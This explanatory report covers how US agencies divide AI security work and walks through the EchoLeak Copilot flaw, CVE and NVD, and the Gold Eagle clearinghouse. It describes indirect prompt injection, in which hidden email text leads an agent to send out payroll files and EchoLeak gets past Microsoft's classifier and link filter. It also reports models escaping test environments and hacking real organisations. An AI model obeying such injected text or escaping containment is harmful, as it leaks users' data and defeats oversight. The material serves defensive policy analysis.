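# How AI security work is divided between cybersecurity agencies and AI institutes

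## The agencies, their powers and the proposed division of work

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and protecting other systems from attacks or damage by AI. In the United States, two kinds of public body do this work. General cybersecurity bodies are responsible for the security of software and networks of all kinds. The main ones are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, and the security divisions of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency. AI-focused bodies test AI models or write standards for them. The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department centre officially abbreviated as CAISSI since autumn 2026. Britain has a comparable pair, the National Cyber Security Centre and the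 AI Security Institute.

NIST and its predecessor have published computer security standards since the 1970s, and Congress set up CISA in 2018. The US government had no centre for testing advanced AI models until November 2023. By then companies were already building AI into email, office software and programming tools, so the new centre's work partly overlapped with that of the older agencies. How to divide the work between them is still unsettled, and depends on what the work consists of and what each agency has the power to do.

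### Three problems under one name

People use "AI security" to mean attacks on AI systems, attacks made with AI, and defence using AI. These problems have different victims and often need different skills.

An outsider could attack a company through its AI agent, an AI system that takes actions through software tools with limited human direction. If the agent has access to the company's mail and files, the outsider can send an email with a line of white text on a white background that instructs the agent to collect the payroll files and send them to a certain address. A person would not see the line, but the agent reads it with the rest of the message. The agent's language model receives both its owner's instructions and the material it reads as text, so it cannot reliably tell them apart. If the model follows the hidden line, the agent sends the files out using permissions the company granted.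 The outsider does not need to guess a password or exploit the usual kind of programming error. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection.

Other attacks on AI systems include planting corrupt examples in a model's training data and stealing its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. An intruder can also get in through a badly configured cloud account or an unpatched web server that the AI runs on. General cybersecurity bodies have dealt with those two weaknesses for decades.

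Attackers can use AI as a tool against victims who have no AI of their own. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined such attacks in its November 2026 technology assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity*. The assessment draws on published literature, agency documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts. GAO's main finding was that AI magnifies traditional cyberattacks by helping attackers write convincing fraudulent messages, produce deepfakes, aim more precisely and work faster and on a larger scale. GAO also saw an emerging trend of attackers using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

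Two incidents in the assessment show how much these attacks can differ. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign against devices with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. The attacker got in with credentials stolen in earlier incidents. AI gave an unskilled person unusual reach, but ordinary security practice would probably have closed most of the gaps. In June 2026 an attacker built a laboratory for improving malicious software. AI agents searched security research for new attack techniques, matched them to known cybersecurity frameworks, tried them against different security products in test environments and reported the results. Better passwords would do little to prevent this kind of development. GAO took both cases from industry reporting, so they illustrate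 methods but don't show how common such attacks are.

In some incidents, AI models have carried out attacks without an outsider directing them. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed escapes over the summer of 2026, in which their models got out of test environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Part of the remedy was for developers to secure their own test environments. An agency that worked only on criminals' use of AI, or only on protecting AI from criminals, would miss such cases.

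Using AI for defence is the oldest of these activities. GAO noted that defenders have used some types of AI for decades. Newer generative systems, which produce text or code, have widened what defenders can do. They now use these systems to look for vulnerabilities in source code, sift large amounts of network information and scan systems in ways that account for newly discovered flaws. GAO warned that generative AI can also expand the attack surface, the sum of the places where an attacker might get in. For example, if a generative system reads incoming mail to detect fraud, an attacker can try to hijack it through that mail.

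The experts GAO consulted named further obstacles. There are no widely accepted criteria for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so buyers of defensive products have no agreed test to ask for. Organisations lack people with AI skills, and the frameworks they use have fallen behind the technology. Several experts also complained of fragmented regulation and too little data sharing.

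GAO set out 16 policy options in response. Four concern gaps in guidance and practice, and include harmonising cybersecurity requirements and improving the exchange of threat information. Three concern research, including work on identity management for agents (how a computer system establishes which agent is acting, and on whose authority) and more environments for testing AI. Seven deal with the governance of AI tools, for example by requiring a human to authorise consequential actions, or by keeping a predictable, rule-based fallback for critical functions in case an AI system fails. The remaining two concern the workforce. GAO presented these as options to choose from and addressed them to "policymakers", a term it uses broadly to include legislatures, agencies, standards organisations and industry. Some options are clearly traditional cybersecurity work and others are clearly AI measurement,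 but several, such as identity management for agents, could go to either a cybersecurity agency or an AI institute.

### What each agency can order and what it can only recommend

CISA's strongest power is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must carry out. Its legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), the main law on the security of the government's own computers. In November 2021, CISA opened a catalogue of software flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and ordered civilian agencies to repair each one by a set date. A directive could also cover an AI product that a civilian agency uses. It would legally bind only the agency, but it might well affect the vendor too. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security told agencies to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software. The order did not bind Kaspersky,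 but the company lost its federal customers.

CISA mostly advises everyone else, though Congress has given it a few limited powers to compel action. It can subpoena an internet provider to learn who owns a vulnerable device in critical infrastructure, but it cannot then make the owner repair it. A 2022 law also tells CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its AI work so far has been advisory. Its list of AI publications includes a playbook for voluntarily sharing AI-related security information, a paper that treats adversarial testing of AI as a branch of established software testing, and an article arguing that AI must be secure by design like any other software. By November 2026, CISA had been through workforce cuts and nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief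 Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

NIST issues no directives, and its documents are binding only when another body makes them so. It drafts Federal Information Processing Standards, which the Secretary of Commerce can make compulsory for federal systems, and FISMA obliges agencies to comply with them. One of these standards requires agencies to choose protections from NIST's large catalogue of controls, which are individual security requirements such as giving each user only the access they need. The Office of Management and Budget, which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, also instructs them to follow NIST's security guidelines. Organisations outside government may use, adapt or ignore the catalogue unless a contract or regulator requires them to follow it. Defence contractors, for instance, must meet a NIST standard for protecting sensitive information because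 the Pentagon writes that duty into their contracts.

Under this arrangement, an AI requirement added to NIST's general catalogue can become compulsory for federal systems through an existing process, while a free-standing AI guideline would first need a new process to make it compulsory.

CAISI tests models and publishes voluntary guidelines. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI and for joint research on securing it. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for possible backdoors (hidden means of access or control). It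 develops guidelines with other parts of NIST for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

None of those tasks gives CAISI the power to demand a model from an unwilling company, stop its release, or make anybody follow a guideline. CAISI's influence over private developers comes from its expertise and their wish to cooperate. It can also influence them through government purchasing. NIST has announced a memorandum of understanding between CAISI and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to support the evaluation of AI in federal procurement. The results of a voluntary test can matter a good deal if a government buyer reads them.

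The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, protects national security systems, which CISA's directives do not cover. These are the networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence operations. A presidential memorandum of January 2022 gave the NSA's director authority to issue binding directives for them. The NSA opened an AI Security Center in 2023. The centre's best-known product is guidance on deploying AI systems securely, which it published with CISA and foreign partners. Private companies are not required to follow this guidance.

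The National Cyber Director advises the president and coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government, but does not command the agencies. On 20 November 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the departure of the director, Sean Cairncross. Three days later, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would fill the post temporarily while Kirsten Davies sought Senate confirmation.

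The Treasury is new to this list and better known for its work on bank security. President Trump added it through Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The Treasury leads the clearinghouse he ordered to coordinate efforts to find and repair software vulnerabilities with AI.

### CAISI's names and its place in the Commerce Department

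CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*, it was founded within NIST in November 2023, when the Biden administration announced it at Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Commerce Department created it without a dedicated act of Congress, which has made it easy for later officials to alter. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its emphasis also changed. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for CAISI. Two concerned security: the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, and competition with China.

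The latest name follows from an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. It defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. It also gives the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute.

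An "SI system" in a federal document from late 2026 may be a customer service chatbot, even though "superintelligence" in ordinary technical usage means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". CAISI adopted the new vocabulary quickly and by mid-October was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change gave it no new power. The security guidance it issued that month with CISA and the NSA used "SI" throughout but was as voluntary as its earlier work.

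CAISI's position on the organisation chart is not entirely clear, but several facts put it inside NIST. The March 2026 slides show it as one of two parts of NIST's AI work, alongside the Information Technology Laboratory, which houses NIST's cybersecurity staff. When CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST also hosts the centre's web page, and its news pages credit "NIST CAISSI" with a draft on how to measure the extra ability that AI gives its users, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

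Other descriptions set CAISI further apart from NIST. Garance Burke of the Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although the same article says its acting director is the head of its "parent institute". The centre's web page says CAISI works "with NIST organizations" and "with NIST staff", as if NIST were a separate organisation. On balance, the evidence favours treating CAISI as part of NIST, with its own mission and, in practice, a good deal of separate direction.

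Much of that direction now comes from the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information on 12 October, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Cairncross, then still National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November Burke, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed people and describe a working arrangement, and neither reports a legal transfer of the centre out of Commerce. Cairncross has since left, and if his share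 in managing CAISI belongs to the office he held, it passes to Clayton, whom Trump had already named as his AI czar in October.

CAISI is small. Burke put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April 2026. His successor, Fall, left after about three months, and CAISI has had no permanent head since. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. It still publishes guidelines, including the draft now open for comment.

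Part of the boundary between general cybersecurity and AI security lies within a single department, and by most signs within a single institute. If NIST's cybersecurity staff and CAISI disagree about who should write a guideline on agents, one person can decide, because the same person is currently the director of one and acting head of the other. CISA and the NSA answer to two other cabinet secretaries, so a disagreement with either has to be negotiated or taken to the White House.

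### The proposed split and its two alternatives

The basic proposal is that general cybersecurity bodies should protect the whole software ecosystem, including AI, while AI-focused bodies write guidelines for problems specific to AI.

The split would apply roughly as follows to the company whose agent sent out the payroll files. NIST's general standards would cover how much access any software should have to payroll data, and how the company should record what its software does and respond to a breach. CISA would warn other organisations, and could order civilian agencies to act if they used the same product. CAISI would deal with the hidden line of text. It would measure how often current models follow hidden instructions like it, compare the available defences, and write guidance on building and testing agents with that risk in mind. Somebody would still have to decide which parts of an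 incident are specific to AI, and make sure the general and AI-specific guidance were compatible.

One alternative is to leave all AI security work with the general cybersecurity bodies. CISA and NIST's security divisions would treat agent hijacking as one more class of vulnerability. They would hire or borrow specialists to test models and publish the results as part of their ordinary guidance. CAISI would close or work only on matters outside security, such as AI adoption and competition with China.

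The other alternative is to give one AI body responsibility for all AI security. For the company with the hijacked agent, that body would set the rules on both the agent's access to files and its resistance to hidden instructions, and would receive any incident report. CISA and NIST would remain responsible for other software. An AI body with CAISI's present powers could do this only by giving advice. It would need new authority from Congress to give orders to federal agencies, as CISA does, or to private developers. None of these agencies can currently give orders to private developers in the ordinary course of security work.

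## A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the channels for reporting it

An attack much like the imagined theft of payroll files was possible in early 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells with Outlook, Word and its other office programs. Copilot searches a user's mail, files and chats to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let a single crafted email make Copilot pass some of that material to the sender without the user clicking on anything. The researchers and Microsoft followed the software industry's usual process for handling flaws, which mostly worked but did not address what had made the attack possible.

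### What Aim Security found and what Microsoft repaired

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*), and the public learned of it in June. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after the fix. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, as Information Security Buzz reported, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw against real victims, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

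*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out several conditions the attack needed at once: an outsider could email the user, Copilot could read the organisation's documents, its language model followed instructions in text it had retrieved, and data could leave for a server the attacker controlled. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University add that the email had to evade a Microsoft classifier meant to catch hidden instructions and get round a filter that removed links.

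The only elements of the EchoLeak case specific to AI are the model following instructions in retrieved text and the classifier meant to catch those instructions. Security engineers have worried for decades about mail from strangers, programs with too much access and unguarded routes out of a network. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft called the flaw "AI command injection", after an older type of attack in which a program treats an outsider's input as a command.

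Microsoft and NIST both scored the flaw with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3, which counts as critical, and NIST's database lists it at 7.5, which counts as high. Both judged the attack easy, because an attacker could mount it over the internet without an account or any help from the user. Version 3.1 of the formula assigns 3.9 points for this. NIST counted a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage, which adds 3.6 points and gives 7.5. Microsoft also counted some loss of integrity and judged that the attack changed "scope", meaning that a flaw in one component exposed resources protected by a different component. These two judgements raise the damage score to 4.7, and the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 when scope changes, so Microsoft's score is (3.9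 + 4.7) × 1.08, or about 9.3.

Scope is hard to judge in an AI assistant. Copilot already had permission to read the user's files, so an analyst could reasonably say that the attacker crossed no boundary and only used the assistant's existing access. Another could reply that a stranger's email should never have been able to direct that access. CVSS 3.1 dates from 2019, before products like Copilot existed, and two competent scorers can differ by almost two points. An organisation that sets repair deadlines by severity would set different deadlines for a 9.3 and a 7.5. Writing agreed guidance on scoring agents would be a modest job, and would need both the people who maintain the formula and people who test agents.

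Microsoft fixed the flaw for all customers at once, which was quicker for them than an ordinary patch but left them little to check. A vulnerability record normally lists the unsafe versions of a program so that administrators can find and replace them. In the copy of EchoLeak's record kept by GCVE, a European vulnerability database, the field for the affected version of Copilot contains only a dash. Microsoft did not begin issuing public identifiers for critical cloud service flaws that customers need not fix themselves until June 2024. Cloud software generally leaves customers little to check, whether or not it contains a language model.

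### Why the weakness outlasts the patch

Microsoft had already fixed a similar flaw in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that a researcher found in February 2024, in which a fraudulent email made Copilot look up sensitive information in the user's inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim reported an attack that needed no click.

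Other companies' products had the same kind of flaw. In June 2025 researchers reported an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account. Hidden text in an email instructed the feature to find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data would have left from the service's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might not have noticed. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and there was no evidence of victims. Willison, a programmer who has followed these attacks, wrote in June 2025 that the same pattern had appeared in a dozen products.

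Each repair closed one path. Closing them all would require a model that could reliably tell instructions from other text. Database programmers solved a comparable problem. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms. To stop this, programmers sent the command and the user's input separately, so that the database would never treat the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can train a model to ignore suspicious instructions and put classifiers in front of it, but both methods work only some of the time, and EchoLeak got past one such classifier.

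Defenders have options even without a complete cure. Willison's rule of thumb is that data theft becomes possible when one system combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these stops the theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. An administrator could, for instance, block the assistant from contacting unknown servers or keep it away from payroll data. These are traditional security measures, but an assistant that cannot read mail or use the web is less useful.

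General cybersecurity bodies already have ways to handle flaws without a patch. In a diagram of the disclosure process, CISA notes that "not everything can or will be patched" and lists countermeasures and detection signatures alongside updates. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of weakness types, has had an entry for malicious input to language models since late 2024. The older system therefore provides a name for the weakness and ways to limit the damage. But buyers cannot learn from it how often a given model will follow a hidden instruction, or whether the newest defence has helped. That takes repeated testing on many models, which no vulnerability record requires.

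### The public vulnerability system in 2026

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a programme that since 1999 has given each publicly known flaw one identifier, so that different organisations can be sure they mean the same flaw. CISA is the programme's only federal sponsor and pays MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to help run it. More than 530 authorised organisations assign the identifiers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). Many are software vendors that number the flaws in their own products. Microsoft is one of them, so it issued EchoLeak's identifier and its first severity score.

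The CVE programme nearly lost its funding while Microsoft was still working on EchoLeak. In April 2025, MITRE warned that its government contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it within hours. Cybersecurity Dive reported that experts at the DEF CON hacking conference that August described the programme as shaky and in need of reform. CISA responded in September by publicly claiming leadership of the programme in a post by its head of cybersecurity (Andersen, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*).

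By August 2026 the programme was running normally but still depended on one American sponsor. Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, had tried to write it into law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the amendment, CISA and NIST would have drawn up a modernisation plan, and a 15-member board would have set policy. Both agencies would have had permanent seats on the board, while CAISI would have had no seat of its own, though NIST could presumably have sent someone from the centre. The House Rules Committee did not select the amendment for debate, so it never came to a vote. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who runs CISA's vulnerability coordination, told the Black Hat security conference that legal recognition would help but detailed rules might do harm. She cited a new pilot scheme that lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their own models discover.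 She said the programme might want people with AI expertise among its leaders, and a law fixing who may sit on its boards could make that harder.

In Cerkovnik's pilot, a general programme takes on AI work without a new agency. But the pilot covers the use of AI to find flaws in all kinds of software. Flaws in AI products themselves, such as EchoLeak, still go through the existing numbering process.

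NIST runs the second part of the system, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which dates from 2005. Its analysts add a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products to each new CVE record. Scanning tools rely on these additions to identify which of a company's computers need attention. In early 2024 the analysts fell badly behind. CISA responded by adding its own assessments to CVE records, under the name Vulnrichment. EchoLeak's record includes one, which CISA updated on 3 November 2026. Two general cybersecurity bodies in different departments were therefore doing partly the same job, and no AI institute was involved.

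NIST has since stopped enriching every record in the database and now concentrates on a smaller set, according to a social media post collected in home.social's *#cisa*. The post is weak evidence, but it fits NIST's other actions. In August 2026 the agency asked the public how it should modernise the database, including with AI. Replies were due by 13 October, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026), a post on a security company's blog. One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system and argued that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional vulnerability management.

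CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, the third part, is the only one with legal force. To qualify, a flaw needs a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy that owners of affected systems can apply. By July 2026 the list had more than 1,600 entries, and agencies were missing deadlines, according to an industry commentator in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*. EchoLeak did not qualify, because nobody had exploited it. Even if someone had, it would have been a poor fit, because the list exists to make agencies install fixes and Microsoft had already installed this one. If attackers had used the flaw before May 2025, the useful order from CISA would have been to switch Copilot off or restrict what it could read.

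In June 2026 CISA issued a binding directive, BOD 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to set repair deadlines by actual risk. Nextgov/FCW reported that some minor flaws can now wait for a system's next major upgrade, while the most dangerous may need action within days. CISA also ended its weekly bulletin of new vulnerabilities on 28 September. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) connected that decision with the directive. Both changes make sense when AI is producing more reports than anyone can act on. A flaw in an assistant that reads confidential mail should rank high under a test of actual risk, if agencies are told what the assistant can reach.

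### The clearinghouse under the Treasury

The same flood of reports led to the clearinghouse. President Trump's June 2026 order, which also set up a scheme for testing models before release, gave the Treasury 30 days to form it. According to the Federal Register, the Treasury was to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and work with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. The clearinghouse would keep different groups from scanning the same software, confirm that reported flaws were real, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. The order gave CAISI no role in the clearinghouse.

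The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was housed in the Treasury, where engineers from government and industry would sort the flaws and work on repairs. Its administrators were still building a way to distribute the details without leaking them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how the clearinghouse would interact with CISA's existing programmes.

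CISA gave a partial answer on 14 August, when it described Gold Eagle as software that receives and checks reports people have produced with AI and removes duplicates. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that a report meeting CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), the platform CISA already used. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, quotes CISA's advice that finders should "continue to use VINCE" for traditional disclosure. As described, the clearinghouse mainly sorts incoming reports for an older programme, which is much less than the order called for and probably more achievable.

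Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has helped researchers and vendors handle flaws for decades, had hosted VINCE with CISA funding since 2020. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reported that CISA opened a replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, which it hosts and manages itself. Within about two months of launching Gold Eagle, the government was therefore replacing the platform on which it relied. Finders who had learned the July arrangements had to learn new ones by November.

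Specialists interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the Treasury should lead. The choice had a practical basis, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. Katie Moussouris, head of the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, replied that coordination depends on trust, and that researchers had built theirs with CERT/CC and CISA. She also thought CERT/CC had too few analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, wanted the government to restaff CISA and leave the rest to industry. These critics have interests of their own. Dan Lorenc, for example, runs Chainguard, which has launched its own hub for coordinating vulnerabilities. The complaint about duplication still has merit,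 because IBM and Red Hat have launched another hub, the Linux Foundation has a third, and all of them would need to exchange findings with Gold Eagle.

Moussouris and Lorenc did see some use for it. Moussouris thought that a centre which checked findings, merged duplicates and told everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well. Lorenc was less worried about false reports, because organisations had become better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense, and thought the government could help most by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Speed matters because, as the security company Mandiant found in March, attackers had working exploits an average of seven days before the patches appeared.

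A central store of unrepaired flaws is also a tempting target, as Moussouris warned. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 financial regulators were answering questions in Congress about their own defences after someone breached a Treasury system. That breach has no known link to the clearinghouse, but it gives companies a reason to ask how the Treasury will protect what they send.

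Companies also want to know whether sharing information could get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields firms from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about threats and defences. It was due to expire on 30 September 2026. In July a senior official told reporters that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". The Wiley Rein lawyers suggested using contracts instead if the protection lapsed or did not cover everything the clearinghouse does. A lapse could make a company's lawyers reluctant to let it share information about flaws in other firms' products, though it would not stop a researcher from reporting a flaw.

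Gold Eagle would have contributed little to the response to EchoLeak. Someone can find such a flaw with an AI tool and report it to the clearinghouse, but the clearinghouse's most promising function is to get patches to many operators quickly, and Microsoft's customers had nothing to install. The makers of other assistants most needed to hear about EchoLeak, because their products might follow instructions in the same kind of email.

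### The AI-ISAC, still a plan

The AI-ISAC was meant to share that sort of information. An ISAC, or information sharing and analysis center, is a membership body through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks, usually with some government involvement. Banks have had one since 1999. In July 2025 President Trump's AI Action Plan called for the first ISAC devoted to a technology, and assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to establish it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the AI-ISAC would help AI companies exchange information on threats and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators about problems such as vulnerabilities in AI models.

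Progress on the AI-ISAC was slow. Before he became CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen told reporters that a draft memorandum was circulating among agencies, that officials were considering more than one option and that there was no timeline. He wanted to get the design right so that companies would not set up a parallel group of their own. In December 2026 the AI-ISAC still had no known opening date, about 17 months after the plan called for it. The Treasury had formed its clearinghouse in about six weeks. One agency was clearly in charge of the clearinghouse and had a legal deadline from the president, while three offices shared responsibility for the AI-ISAC. This does not prove that shared responsibility caused the delay, because a membership body for competing companies is also harder to design than an intake system.

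The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrote in June 2026 that the clearinghouse mirrored the AI-ISAC proposal. The two are alike in form, since both ask AI companies to share security information voluntarily, would pass warnings to infrastructure operators, and involve Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director. They also compete for the same participants. SC Media reported that Anthropic, an expected participant in Gold Eagle, had promised federal officials advance access to threat intelligence, which is the kind of material an ISAC handles. If the AI-ISAC opens, an AI company could end up briefing two federal projects on the same discovery.

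The two differ more in subject. The clearinghouse uses AI to protect all kinds of software, and it treats a flaw in an AI product like any other software flaw. The AI-ISAC would deal with both threats to AI systems and attacks made with them, and it would have a formal connection to CAISI's testers. Merging the two would reduce duplication, but the combined body would need to give CAISI a role and cover weaknesses that several AI products share. Otherwise the government would lose the only planned channel for informing its AI institute about attacks on AI.

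### Where to report the next such flaw

A person who finds a flaw like EchoLeak should first report it to the company that makes the assistant. That company can reproduce the attack, repair its servers and, if authorised, issue the CVE identifier. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the finder should also tell the model's developer, since a change to the model may protect other products. In July 2026 CISA, with the NSA and the British, Dutch and Japanese bodies that handle ordinary vulnerabilities, published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which advises companies on receiving such reports. EchoLeak did not require a different procedure at this first stage.

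If the company ignores or disputes the report, or if several companies have the same problem, the finder should go to CISA through VINCE-NT. CISA has accepted vulnerability reports only there since 17 November 2026, according to the notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. CERT/CC also still takes reports and can issue an identifier, though it tells users that it typically issues one only after the vendor has declined. Gold Eagle makes more sense for an organisation whose AI tools have produced hundreds of findings than for one researcher with a single flaw to report. A finder who sees signs that attackers are already using the flaw also has an incident to report, through separate channels. Lorenc expected every discovery to come with "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

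None of these steps brings the case to CAISI. The company or CISA could pass it on, and CAISI could then try the attack on other models, but the published procedures contain no instruction to forward it. A standing agreement to share hijacking cases with CAISI, with the finder's consent and after the immediate repair, would take little effort. It would give CAISI real attacks for its tests and leave CISA in charge of the report.

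CERT/CC's report form could also be better suited to AI. It has fields for a product's name and version, but the version of a hosted assistant is often "unknown", and the company may replace the model between the report and the test. It has no field for how many of the finder's attempts succeeded, though the same email may work against a language model one day and fail the next. The form also lets a finder describe several vulnerabilities together only if they affect the same product, so someone who gets one hidden instruction to work on three companies' assistants has to file three reports and explain in the free-text box that they are about the same weakness.

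## NIST's AI additions to its general security standards

Microsoft could fix EchoLeak only after someone found it. NIST writes security standards on how organisations should set up, run and check their systems, partly to limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. Its cybersecurity staff have dealt with AI mainly by adding to these standards, which government and industry already used, and have not written a separate set.

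### The framework and the catalogue

The Cybersecurity Framework lists the results that a good security programme should achieve. NIST published it in 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, and widened it to all organisations in version 2.0, released in February 2024. The results fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under "protect", for example, an organisation should decide who may have access to what, enforce those decisions and review them. Each organisation chooses how to achieve these results. Companies use the framework voluntarily, while federal agencies have had to use it since a 2017 executive order.

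NIST Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is the catalogue of controls from which federal agencies must choose their protections. The fifth revision, from 2020, has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, which are optional additions that strengthen a control. They range from passwords to fire protection. No system needs all of them, so an agency first rates the harm a breach of the system could do as low, moderate or high, then takes the baseline for that rating, a ready-made selection from the catalogue. The moderate baseline has nearly 300 items. The agency then adjusts the selection and fills in blanks that NIST leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, explains how assessors should check each control by examining records, interviewing staff and running tests.

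An overlay is a set of such adjustments that many organisations can share. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list overlays for industrial equipment, national security systems and high-performance computing, and one that CISA wrote for especially valuable federal systems. Any interested group may write an overlay, so an AI institute could adapt the catalogue to AI without taking charge of it.

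Overlays have less legal force than the catalogue. NIST offers the AI overlays as a starting point and does not require anyone to use them. A federal agency already has to apply least privilege to an AI agent, because that control is in the moderate baseline. It would have to follow an overlay's extra advice on agents only if its own management or the Office of Management and Budget adopted the overlay.

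### Secure development and names for attacks

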